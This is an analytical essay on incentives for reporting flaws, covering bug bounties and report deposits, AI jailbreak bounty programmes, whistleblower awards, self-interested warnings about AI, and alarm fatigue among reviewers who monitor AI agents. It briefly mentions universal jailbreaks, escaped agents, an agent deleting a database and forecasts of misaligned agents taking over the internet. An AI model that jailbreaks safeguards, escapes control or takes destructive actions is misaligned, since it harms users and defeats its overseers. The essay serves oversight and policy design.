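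Good reports also exhausted curl's maintainers. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that they could rest, as *curl summer of bliss* announced. Since 26 October, it has handled minor flaws in public, hoping that more people will help. Stenberg (2026) describes the key maintainers as strained and overloaded in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues that maintainers can't ignore AI-generated reports because many describe real problems.

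An accurate report may still describe something the receiver would not want to pay for. In November Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so the suggested repair would have created the flaw the report warned about. The precision of this batch was 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any bug does. If an AI developer pays for "safety problems" without defining them, most of the reports it receives will lead to the same dispute about what qualifies.

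### Making hunters check first

Laszka and colleagues compared three ways to make hunters check their reports. A company can accept reports only from people whose past submissions were accurate enough, limit how many reports each person may file, or raise the bounty and deduct an amount for every invalid report. The researchers call the last option a validation reward. The table shows how much each policy improved the company's payoff in the model.

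| Policy | All hunters check equally well | Some hunters check less well |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on number of reports | 55% | 13% |
| Validation reward | 69% | 52% |

The validation reward works best with a mixed group of hunters because it lets each one decide how much checking is worthwhile, whereas a minimum accuracy requirement holds everyone to the same standard. A limit on the number of reports is easy to set wrongly, and one that is too strict leaves the company worse off than having no policy. If the bounty is low, any of the three policies may drive hunters away.

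These percentages depend on the numbers the researchers chose, but there is some support from practice. HackerOne said that minimum accuracy requirements and report limits together cut its share of invalid reports from 54% to about 25%. This is HackerOne's account of its own reform, and it does not show how many valid reports the restrictions kept out.

Checking cannot prevent duplicates, because two careful hunters can find the same flaw. *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) notes that duplicates outnumbered valid reports at Google and on Bugcrowd. *Devising Effective Policies for Bug-Bounty Platforms and Security Vulnerability Discovery* (Zhao, Laszka and Grossklags, 2017) treats this misallocated effort as a problem distinct from poor incentives. One remedy is to direct different hunters to different parts of a product.

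The model omits a practical weakness of the validation reward. A company can deduct money only from someone who has earned some, so a newcomer can send ten invented reports and disappear without losing anything. A banned user can do the same by returning under another name.

### A deposit on every report

A deposit solves this by collecting the money when the hunter files and returning it only if the report is valid. In the earlier example, a hunter can win $500 for $1 worth of time, and therefore files at any confidence above 0.2%. A deposit of $25 raises this threshold to (25 + 1)/(500 + 25), or 5%, and a deposit of $100 raises it to 101/600, or 17%.

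A deposit can also make it worthwhile to check a flaw before reporting it. Suppose a hunter is 20% sure of a flaw and needs two days to check it, during which a rival might file first. Without a deposit, filing at once is worth 0.2 × $500 − $1 = $99, while checking first and filing only if the flaw is real is worth about $81, not counting the hunter's labour. A $25 deposit reduces the value of filing at once to $79, and a $100 deposit reduces it to $19. The hunter then does better to check first, provided that the company refunds deposits on duplicates.

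Deposits deter poor people as well as careless ones. With a $100 deposit, a report with an even chance of success has an expected gain of $199, but a student may not have $100 to risk. The computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed in 2002 that testers pay the cost of processing their reports, and Laszka and colleagues thought this would stop many hackers from submitting any. A company could waive the deposit for people with a good record, but waiving it for every new account would bring back the careless reports.

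Another drawback is that the company usually decides which reports are valid. If it rejects a valid report, it saves the $500 reward and keeps the deposit. Laszka and colleagues' study of the rules of 111 programmes found that companies often reserve the final decision for themselves. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) describes hunters as often disappointed by how programmes respond. Verdicts can also be inconsistent when reviewers are honest. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), an analysis of 9,942 reports to 316 programmes, offers preliminary evidence that nearly identical reports can get different verdicts and that people with better reputations do slightly better.

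Hunters who expect unfair rejections will demand more certainty before they file:

| Deposit | Threshold if the company accepts every valid report | Threshold if it accepts half of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| $25 | 5% | 10% |
| $100 | 17% | 34% |

The curl programme avoided much of this conflict. In its later years a separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards, so the people who judged the reports saved no money by rejecting them. The project also published rejected reports and the discussion of them, so outsiders could see whether it had judged them fairly. A deposit scheme could copy both features and send forfeited deposits to a charity.

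### How much to pay

Raising the reward seems to bring in few extra reports. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) uses HackerOne's data to study what leads hackers to report. An earlier version, Sridhar's thesis *Hacking for Good*, estimates a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 at the median, so a 10% rise in pay brings only 1–2% more reports. The thesis uses instrumental variables, a statistical technique, to separate the effect of pay from other differences between programmes.

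At those elasticities, doubling the reward would increase the number of reports by 7–15%. A company that paid $500 for each of 100 valid reports would now pay $1,000 for each of 107–115, so each additional report would cost it about $4,400–8,000. A small organisation can therefore offer a modest bounty and still attract nearly as many reports as it would with a generous one. The estimate comes from programmes that already existed, before AI made searching easy, so it cannot be used to predict what happens when pay falls to zero.

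Higher pay may still lead hunters to look for more serious flaws. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) examines Google's records, in which most reports did not lead to a bug in any product. After Google raised its rewards for the most serious flaws by up to 200% in July 2024, it received more high-value reports. Some came from experienced hunters who had changed their focus and others from skilled newcomers. A company that wants serious findings should therefore raise the top rewards and leave the lowest unchanged.

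Programmes can also pay for the quality of the write-up. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) predicts that as AI makes suspected bugs easy to generate, programmes will pay more for reports that include a reliable reproduction, the affected versions and a proposed repair. This moves some of the checking from the company to the hunter.

Clear rules cost less than higher rewards. In Laszka and colleagues' sample, programmes that explained how they treat duplicates and public disclosure resolved more bugs. However, the regression covers only 54 programmes, and well-run companies may both write better rules and fix more bugs.

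Money is often not the main reason to report a flaw. Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, found 35 published flaws in curl in about a year (Stenberg, 2026, *A curl audit by Aisle*), and each one advertised Aisle's product. Other finders could earn more than a bounty, for example by selling the flaw to attackers or betting against the company's shares before publishing it.

### Bounties for AI safety flaws

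AI companies have been slower to pay for reports of unsafe model behaviour than for reports of conventional security flaws. A model may answer a dangerous question on one attempt and refuse on the next, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. When OpenAI opened its first bounty programme in April 2023, it offered $200 to $20,000 for security flaws but excluded complaints about what its models wrote. Google's AI bounty, which began in October 2025, pays up to $30,000. It excludes jailbreaks, which get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. Google asks people to report those through the product's feedback button.

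Most existing safety bounties set a narrow target. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a programme that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a set of forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight levels, one of them using a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour of all participants' time, though the other 335 earned nothing.

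In 2025, OpenAI's biological-safety bounties offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that got past all ten test questions. Applicants had to pass vetting and sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. In March 2026 the company added a public programme for other safety problems, mainly the misuse of AI agents. For some of these, the reporter must be able to reproduce the behaviour at least half the time, which gives the reporter and the company a clear test of whether a report is valid.

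Secrecy is sensible here because publishing a working jailbreak could help someone build a weapon. But it also prevents hunters from showing their reports to other people, which is their main defence against an unfair rejection. An outside body with suitable clearance, such as a government AI institute, could hear appeals without making the jailbreak public. Companies could also safely publish how many people took part, how long they spent and how many succeeded. Without these figures, an unclaimed prize might mean only that few people had looked. Anthropic's 3,000 hours without a success are informative because they show readers how hard people tried.

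These programmes pay for reports of flaws, but nobody pays a customer for reporting that an AI agent has deleted a database. A bounty for incidents would be harder to run safely, since a person could provoke an incident to collect the payment. A company might reasonably pay for evidence instead, such as complete logs of an incident it has already confirmed.

### A share of the fine

Bounty programmes often exclude the company's own employees, who may know the most. Some governments pay employees who report problems. The SEC, the US financial regulator, offers them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, but only when the penalties exceed $1 million. In the 2024 financial year it paid 47 people about $255 million, an average of $5.4 million each. That brought the total since the programme began to more than $2.2 billion, paid to 444 people. A few very large awards raise the overall average. The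 largest, in 2023, was nearly $279 million.

Two people submitted more than 14,000 of that year's 24,980 tips. Without them, the SEC would have made one award for roughly every 230 tips instead of one for every 530. At least in that year, these two people accounted for more of the volume than any general rush for money, and a regulator can manage them far more easily than it could manage 14,000 separate tipsters.

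The threshold formula predicts even more weak tips when awards reach millions of dollars. If filing takes $5,000 worth of time and trouble and a successful tip earns $5.4 million, filing is worthwhile at a confidence of only 0.1%. Several rules raise the threshold in practice. Whistleblowers must declare under penalty of perjury that their information is true to the best of their knowledge, and the SEC can permanently bar people who keep making frivolous claims for awards. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous needs a lawyer. Because these lawyers usually work for a share of the award, they have good reason to turn down weak cases, so they do some of the checking that bug hunters skip.

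The SEC's figures do not show how many tips are false. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales provide better evidence in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), a study of frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of what the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. The researchers saw no sign that these rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

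Paying a percentage of the fine also gives the whistleblower a reason to wait. If a violation would bring a $2 million fine today and a $10 million fine next year, a 20% award grows from $400,000 to $2 million. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, but it has to find out when the whistleblower first knew of the violation. With a dangerous AI model, the harm done in that year might be irreversible.

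### Awards when nobody pays a fine

Awards funded by fines under California's AI law would be small. The maximum fine is $1 million, so a 10–30% share of it would be $100,000–300,000. The employee described earlier, with $2 million in unvested shares, faced an expected loss of $200,000 from retaliation. Even the highest award would cover that loss only if the state had at least a two-thirds chance of collecting the full fine. Under the SEC's rule, the employee would receive nothing, because the rule requires penalties of more than $1 million.

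Larger fines can make the same system work. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, made its first whistleblower award, paying more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer whose information helped it collect $81 million in penalties from Hyundai and Kia. The European Union can fine AI companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which could fund awards of that size. However, its whistleblower directive does not require awards.

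Most AI incidents break no law, however, so there is no fine to share with the person who reports them. California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach, so an employee who had warned the state about it could not have claimed part of a fine against OpenAI for failing to report it.

A fixed payment from a fund would avoid this problem. The US State Department already pays for information without needing to fine anyone. It offers up to $10 million for help identifying foreign hackers who attack critical infrastructure for their governments. If five frontier developers each paid $2 million a year into a fund for AI incidents, it could make 20 awards of $500,000 a year. The fund could pay whenever inspectors confirmed a serious incident that they had not known about, whether or not it was illegal. A fixed sum would also give employees no reason to wait for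 the harm to grow, and the risk that a colleague might claim it first would encourage them to report quickly.

The fund would need to refuse anyone who had caused the incident deliberately, and claims would need to be judged by someone who could not keep the money saved by rejecting them. Payment might also discourage some people from reporting. Fiorin's study in Afghanistan found that payment reduced reporting when a report could get a colleague punished, and AI safety teams are small enough for this effect to matter. Letting employees decline the award or give it to charity would help those who want to report without appearing to do it for money.

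## Judging alarms that benefit whoever raises them

A bounty programme pays for a warning only after someone has confirmed it. Many people who warn about AI outside such programmes benefit as soon as an audience believes them, whether or not they turn out to be right. A regulator can't dismiss their warnings for that reason alone, because the people who know most about a danger usually have some stake in it.

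### Who gains from alarm and who gains from calm

| Party | Possible gain from alarm | Possible gain from calm |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Publicity for a powerful product; rules that burden rivals | Sales, investors' confidence, releases on schedule |
| Security vendors | Demand for protection | Trust in products they have already sold |
| Researchers | Attention and funding | Access to companies' models, and jobs there |
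| Campaigners for regulation | Donations and influence | Little |
| Competitors | Customers who leave the company in trouble | No suspicion of the industry as a whole |
| Traders | Profit on bets that a share price will fall | Profit on bets that it will rise |

Developers can want to reassure investors and governments at the same time. In early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them trying to persuade investors that their businesses were sound and governments that their models were not too dangerous. That week OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that it would soon release the model broadly, at first limiting the strongest hacking features to trusted testers. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times*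 article from later that month, which reported that OpenAI's leaders, to avoid delaying releases, had dismissed staff warnings about lax supervision of model tests.

Vendors' motives can be just as mixed. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covers an open letter in which more than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Two of the signatories, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, sell products that would help organisations prepare.

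Benefiting from an alarm makes it weaker evidence, but does not make it false. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw. A disinterested tester would raise the alarm in 80% of cases where the flaw is real and 10% of cases where it isn't, so the tester's alarm raises the probability to 67%. A vendor that profits from the alarm might raise it in 95% of cases where the flaw is real and 60% of cases where it isn't, so the vendor's alarm raises the probability only to 28%. If the vendor would raise the alarm in every case, the probability stays at 20%. It does not fall below 20%, because the vendor's self-interest is not evidence that the danger was invented.

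### When nobody can check the claim

Economists call a claim "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, shows that cheap talk conveys less information as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

Suppose an incident's severity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the speaker knows the figure. The regulator wants its response to match the severity, but the speaker wants a response 10 points stronger. If the regulator believed exact figures, the speaker would report an incident of severity 40 as 50. The regulator would learn to subtract 10, the speaker would start claiming 60, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the figures.

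Reports that use rough categories can still be believable. If "minor" means 0–30 and "serious" means 30–100, the regulator responds at the midpoints, 15 and 65. A speaker who knows that the severity is 20 would like a response of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so the speaker does best by truthfully calling the incident minor. The table gives the finest categories that remain believable in this example.

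| How much stronger a response the speaker wants | Believable categories |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 0–13, 13–47, 47–100 |
| 10 points | 0–30, 30–100 |
| 20 points | 0–10, 10–100 |
| 25 points or more | None |

With a bias of 20, "serious" covers nine-tenths of all incidents, and a regulator who hears the word has learned very little.

Forecasts of disaster are close to cheap talk at first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody could check that in September 2026, but the forecast has a date, so Amodei will lose some credibility if agents are still nowhere near capable of it in late 2027. Crawford and Sobel's basic model leaves out this loss of credibility because the speaker talks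 only once.

### When silence is bad news

If outsiders can verify a claim, a self-interested speaker may end up revealing everything. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981.

Suppose auditors found that five AI companies had 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 serious incidents last year. Each company can publish its count or stay silent, but it can't publish a false count. If all five stay silent, customers assume each had the average, 20. The companies with 0 and 10 look better if they publish, so they do. Customers now assume an average of 30 for the remaining three, which gives the company with 20 a reason to publish. The average for the last two is 35, so the company with 30 publishes too. Only the company with 40 is still silent, and everyone can work out its count.

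In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye explained why this pressure often fails. Suppose there are also five companies that never counted their incidents, and customers can't tell them from companies that are hiding a count. Customers expect 20 incidents, on average, at a company that didn't count. If the two worst companies, with 30 and 40 incidents, also stay silent, the average for all seven silent companies is (5 × 20 + 30 + 40)/7, or about 24, so both look better than they are. The company with 20 still publishes, since 20 is better than 24.

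AI incidents usually fit Dye's version. Before July 2026, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's silence about escaped agents meant that none had escaped, that nobody had looked, or that the company knew of escapes and had not disclosed them. A law that made every developer search its logs and publish a count would restore the pressure to disclose, as long as someone could confirm that the search happened. Evaluators who work inside the laboratories could confirm it.

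### The bet against St. Jude Medical

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters publicly reported that pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical could be hacked, based on findings from MedSec, a small security company. Muddy Waters had already bet that St. Jude's shares would fall, and had tied MedSec's pay to the profits. MedSec had not told St. Jude about the flaws first. It argued that St. Jude had a record of neglecting security and would have suppressed a private warning.

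The shares fell about 5% that day, so the traders gained roughly $5 million for every $100 million they had bet against the stock. They made this profit before anyone could test the devices, so it depended on whether investors believed the report, and only indirectly on whether it was true. The main deterrent to exaggeration was the risk of a lawsuit, and St. Jude sued for defamation within two weeks.

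Part of the evidence was weak. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that the error messages Muddy Waters had presented as signs of a crashed device also appear when a working device isn't connected to a heart. But the central allegation was right. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that an intruder could use flaws in St. Jude's home transmitter to drain an implant's battery or make it deliver inappropriate pacing or shocks. In April it reprimanded the manufacturer for failing to properly consider an outside security assessment from 2014. That August it announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The FDA knew of no patients harmed by hackers.

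Muddy Waters was much less accurate about the consequences. It had said there was a strong possibility that St. Jude would lose close to half its revenue for about two years. That did not happen, and Abbott completed its $25 billion purchase of the company in January 2017. The traders had most reason to exaggerate the size of the damage, which was also the part of the report that nobody could check when it came out.

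### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. The company judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, to secure important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. The announcement was both a safety warning and good publicity. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that it "smells overhyped".

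Some outsiders could test Claude Mythos Preview, including Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with no share in Anthropic's sales. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a step up over earlier models, with significant improvement on simulated attacks that require many steps.

In June, the research group Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on each half of Anthropic's claim. It combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models because they looked at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models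 scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much running them. Aisle, which sells a rival way of finding flaws, said that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

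Anthropic's warning was therefore well founded about exploitation but unproven about discovery. Anthropic also gave up sales by withholding the model, which makes the warning more believable than a press release would have been. The $100 million in credits is weaker evidence of sincerity, because credits for a company's own product cost it less than their face value and may win customers.

### Weaknesses in unnamed algorithms

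On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

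This would have been weak evidence if it had come only from the companies. But the US National Security Agency (NSA) had already warned on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, and the companies confirmed that the NSA was referring to their discoveries. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, backed the NSA, saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

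The agency has no product to promote, so this is much better evidence than the companies' word. It is still imperfect, because the agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and the public can't tell how far the agency checked the mathematics itself. The agency also wants organisations to adopt the new standards by its deadlines, and Whitehouse used the discovery to insist that these "aren't optional". But the agency did not bring the deadlines forward, and still gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030.

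Without details, the public could not judge the scale of the problem. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. The companies' reassurance was as hard to check as their warning, and they had reasons to offer both. Anthropic's shares had been trading for just over two weeks, and both companies opposed restrictions on cryptographic research by American AI companies.

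Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES, and stated that neither affected systems in use. Even so, outsiders could check the HAWK attack more easily than the AES one. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that anyone could run the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up. A computer can check the proof of such a result, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem describes the right problem.

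Naming the algorithms in December might have helped attackers. The companies could still have published a cryptographic fingerprint of each paper, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone alters a word. When the papers appear, readers could confirm that the companies had not strengthened their findings after publishing the fingerprints.

### The charge of regulatory capture

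Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of it. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Sacks alleged a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in reply to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Clark called the attack "perplexing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, answered that AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics".

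The dispute became more specific in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside laboratories, and limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks objected that such requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

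The objection is sound for a rule that covers every company. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would equal 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but twice the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million. A revenue threshold removes most of this problem. If the rule applied only above $500 million, the line California's AI law draws for large developers, the same cost would stay below 4% of revenue. But exempting small companies leaves out some dangers. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

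*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Some have already slowed down without it. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, and in September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies also had technical reasons for these decisions. A joint slowdown also carries a legal risk. Lau and colleagues describe a proposed class action in which four subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

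A leading company loses less from a delay that binds everyone than from one it takes alone. If it is six months ahead and stops for six weeks, it loses almost a quarter of its lead unless the law stops its rivals too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei replies to such criticism that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The delays Anthropic imposes on itself are better evidence of this than the laws it recommends for everyone.

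Sacks's side has interests too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) observes that Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley technology interests, which may gain from light regulation. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks has also suggested someone "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warning went viral in September. Coxon had accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". It would be odd for Anthropic to arrange an accusation against itself, though the publicity did help the case for regulation.

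The danger may be real even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives. In the late 1980s DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support international limits on them and stood to profit from selling substitutes, but CFCs really were destroying the ozone layer.

### Four tests for a self-interested alarm

The most important question is whether someone without a stake can check the claim, because a good check makes the speaker's motive irrelevant. If the details are too dangerous to publish, a regulator can appoint an expert with security clearance and pay the same fee whatever the expert finds. The expert should report separately on whether the flaw exists and how much harm it could do, since St. Jude's critics were wrong about the damage even though the flaws were real.

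*Does the speaker give anything up by raising the alarm?* The sacrifice has to be one that a bluffer would refuse to make. Companies gave up almost nothing by signing August's open letter, whereas a company that withholds a finished model loses revenue. Employees who resign over a danger may lose unvested shares. Such sacrifices are evidence only of sincerity, and sincere people can be mistaken.

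One check on an alarm is whether whoever raised it would also have reported the opposite result. If a harmless model goes through 20 tests, each with a 5% chance of an alarming result by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look alarming. A vendor that publishes only that result can cause a scare even if everything it writes is true. Regulators should therefore give more weight to testers who list their tests in advance and publish every result. MedSec would have failed this check, because it could not have made money from a report that St. Jude's devices were safe.

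*Did the speaker disclose any financial positions?* Muddy Waters did, so investors could discount its report. But disclosure is a weak safeguard by itself. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked some participants to advise others on the value of a jar of coins. Advisers whose pay rose with the other person's estimate exaggerated more when they had to disclose that incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

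An AI regulator could require anyone who bets on an unpublished flaw to hand over the evidence before trading. Banning such bets would remove the temptation to exaggerate, but it would also remove the money that paid for MedSec's findings about flaws that St. Jude had not fixed after its own security assessment.

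## Keeping reviewers alert when most alarms are false

A public warning from a leading AI company gets expert attention because it is unusual. But most alarms about AI systems go to a reviewer who has hundreds of others to check and knows from experience that nearly all will be false. Even honest, well-trained reviewers miss real incidents under these conditions. Psychologists have studied why this happens since the Second World War and have tested several remedies.

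### Mackworth's clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 1943 the British Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. To investigate, the psychologist Norman Mackworth designed a test about as monotonous as the job. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank white dial, one step every second, and had to report when it skipped a step. This happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or on about 1% of steps.

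The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that. In later experiments, at least half of the loss came within the first 15 minutes. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* reports that participants who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely.

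Encouragement helped less than rest. Mackworth warned some participants that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then, but they did no better. A phone call urging participants to try harder did sharply improve their performance, but in *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) class the call as an interruption, like a rest break, and note that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

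These results apply best to people who watch something live, such as an agent at work or a driverless car on the road. Mackworth's signals vanished within a second, whereas an alert in a queue stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it. The National Academies also describe experiments with complex displays in which performance barely fell over several hours, although participants still missed some signals.

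### Missing what is rare

A rested observer can also miss things because they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Wolfe's team later tested newly trained airport screeners, who looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-rayed bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth (Scientific American, *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*). The screeners did better on that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. Experienced specialists also miss more when targets are rare. In a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, mammographers missed 30% of a set of cancers during their ordinary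 clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common (*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*).

People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they require more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence, but their ability to tell targets from clutter did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in the evidence required, so the average probably overstates the effect.

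Dismissing alerts is rational for a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible. If 0.5% of alerts are real, a reviewer who dismisses all of them unread will be right 99.5% of the time. But dismissing them is a mistake when a missed incident does far more harm than a wasted check.

People also tend to miss rare kinds of targets even when other kinds are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied players searching for illegal items in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who reliably catches attempted fraud by AI agents may therefore still overlook a kind of incident that comes up once a year.

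### Alarms that nurses stop hearing

Hospital staff learn to distrust monitors that often sound false alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors sounded 187 times per bed per day. Trained nurses reviewed 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Many true alarms were also of little use. Of the 168 that correctly identified ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

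The proportion of false alarms varies with the equipment and with how researchers define "false". An earlier study found that 86% of 2,942 alarms were false, 6% were true but irrelevant and 8% mattered (*Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data*). *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research that classed only 15.3% of alarms as false.

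Distrust of alarms can be fatal. In 2010, a patient at a prestigious American hospital died after several alarms for a low heart rate. None of the staff on duty recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites a Food and Drug Administration count of 237 deaths from neglected alarms between 2002 and 2004. The count doesn't show how many of those alarms staff ignored because earlier ones had been false.

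A 1995 laboratory experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton makes the link more plausible. About 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If reviewers did the same with a queue in which 0.5% of alerts were real, they would properly examine one alert in 200.

A manager can partly tell whether reviewers are losing attention, have raised their threshold for flagging an alert, or distrust the monitor by looking at how they work. Reviewers whose attention is fading miss more as a shift goes on and recover after a break. Those who have raised their threshold still read each alert but dismiss the doubtful ones, even early in the shift. Those who distrust the monitor close alerts within a second or two. Knowing the cause helps the manager choose a remedy, because breaks won't restore trust in a bad monitor, and reviewers will still tire over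 an eight-hour shift even if the monitor improves.

### Firefighters who start fires

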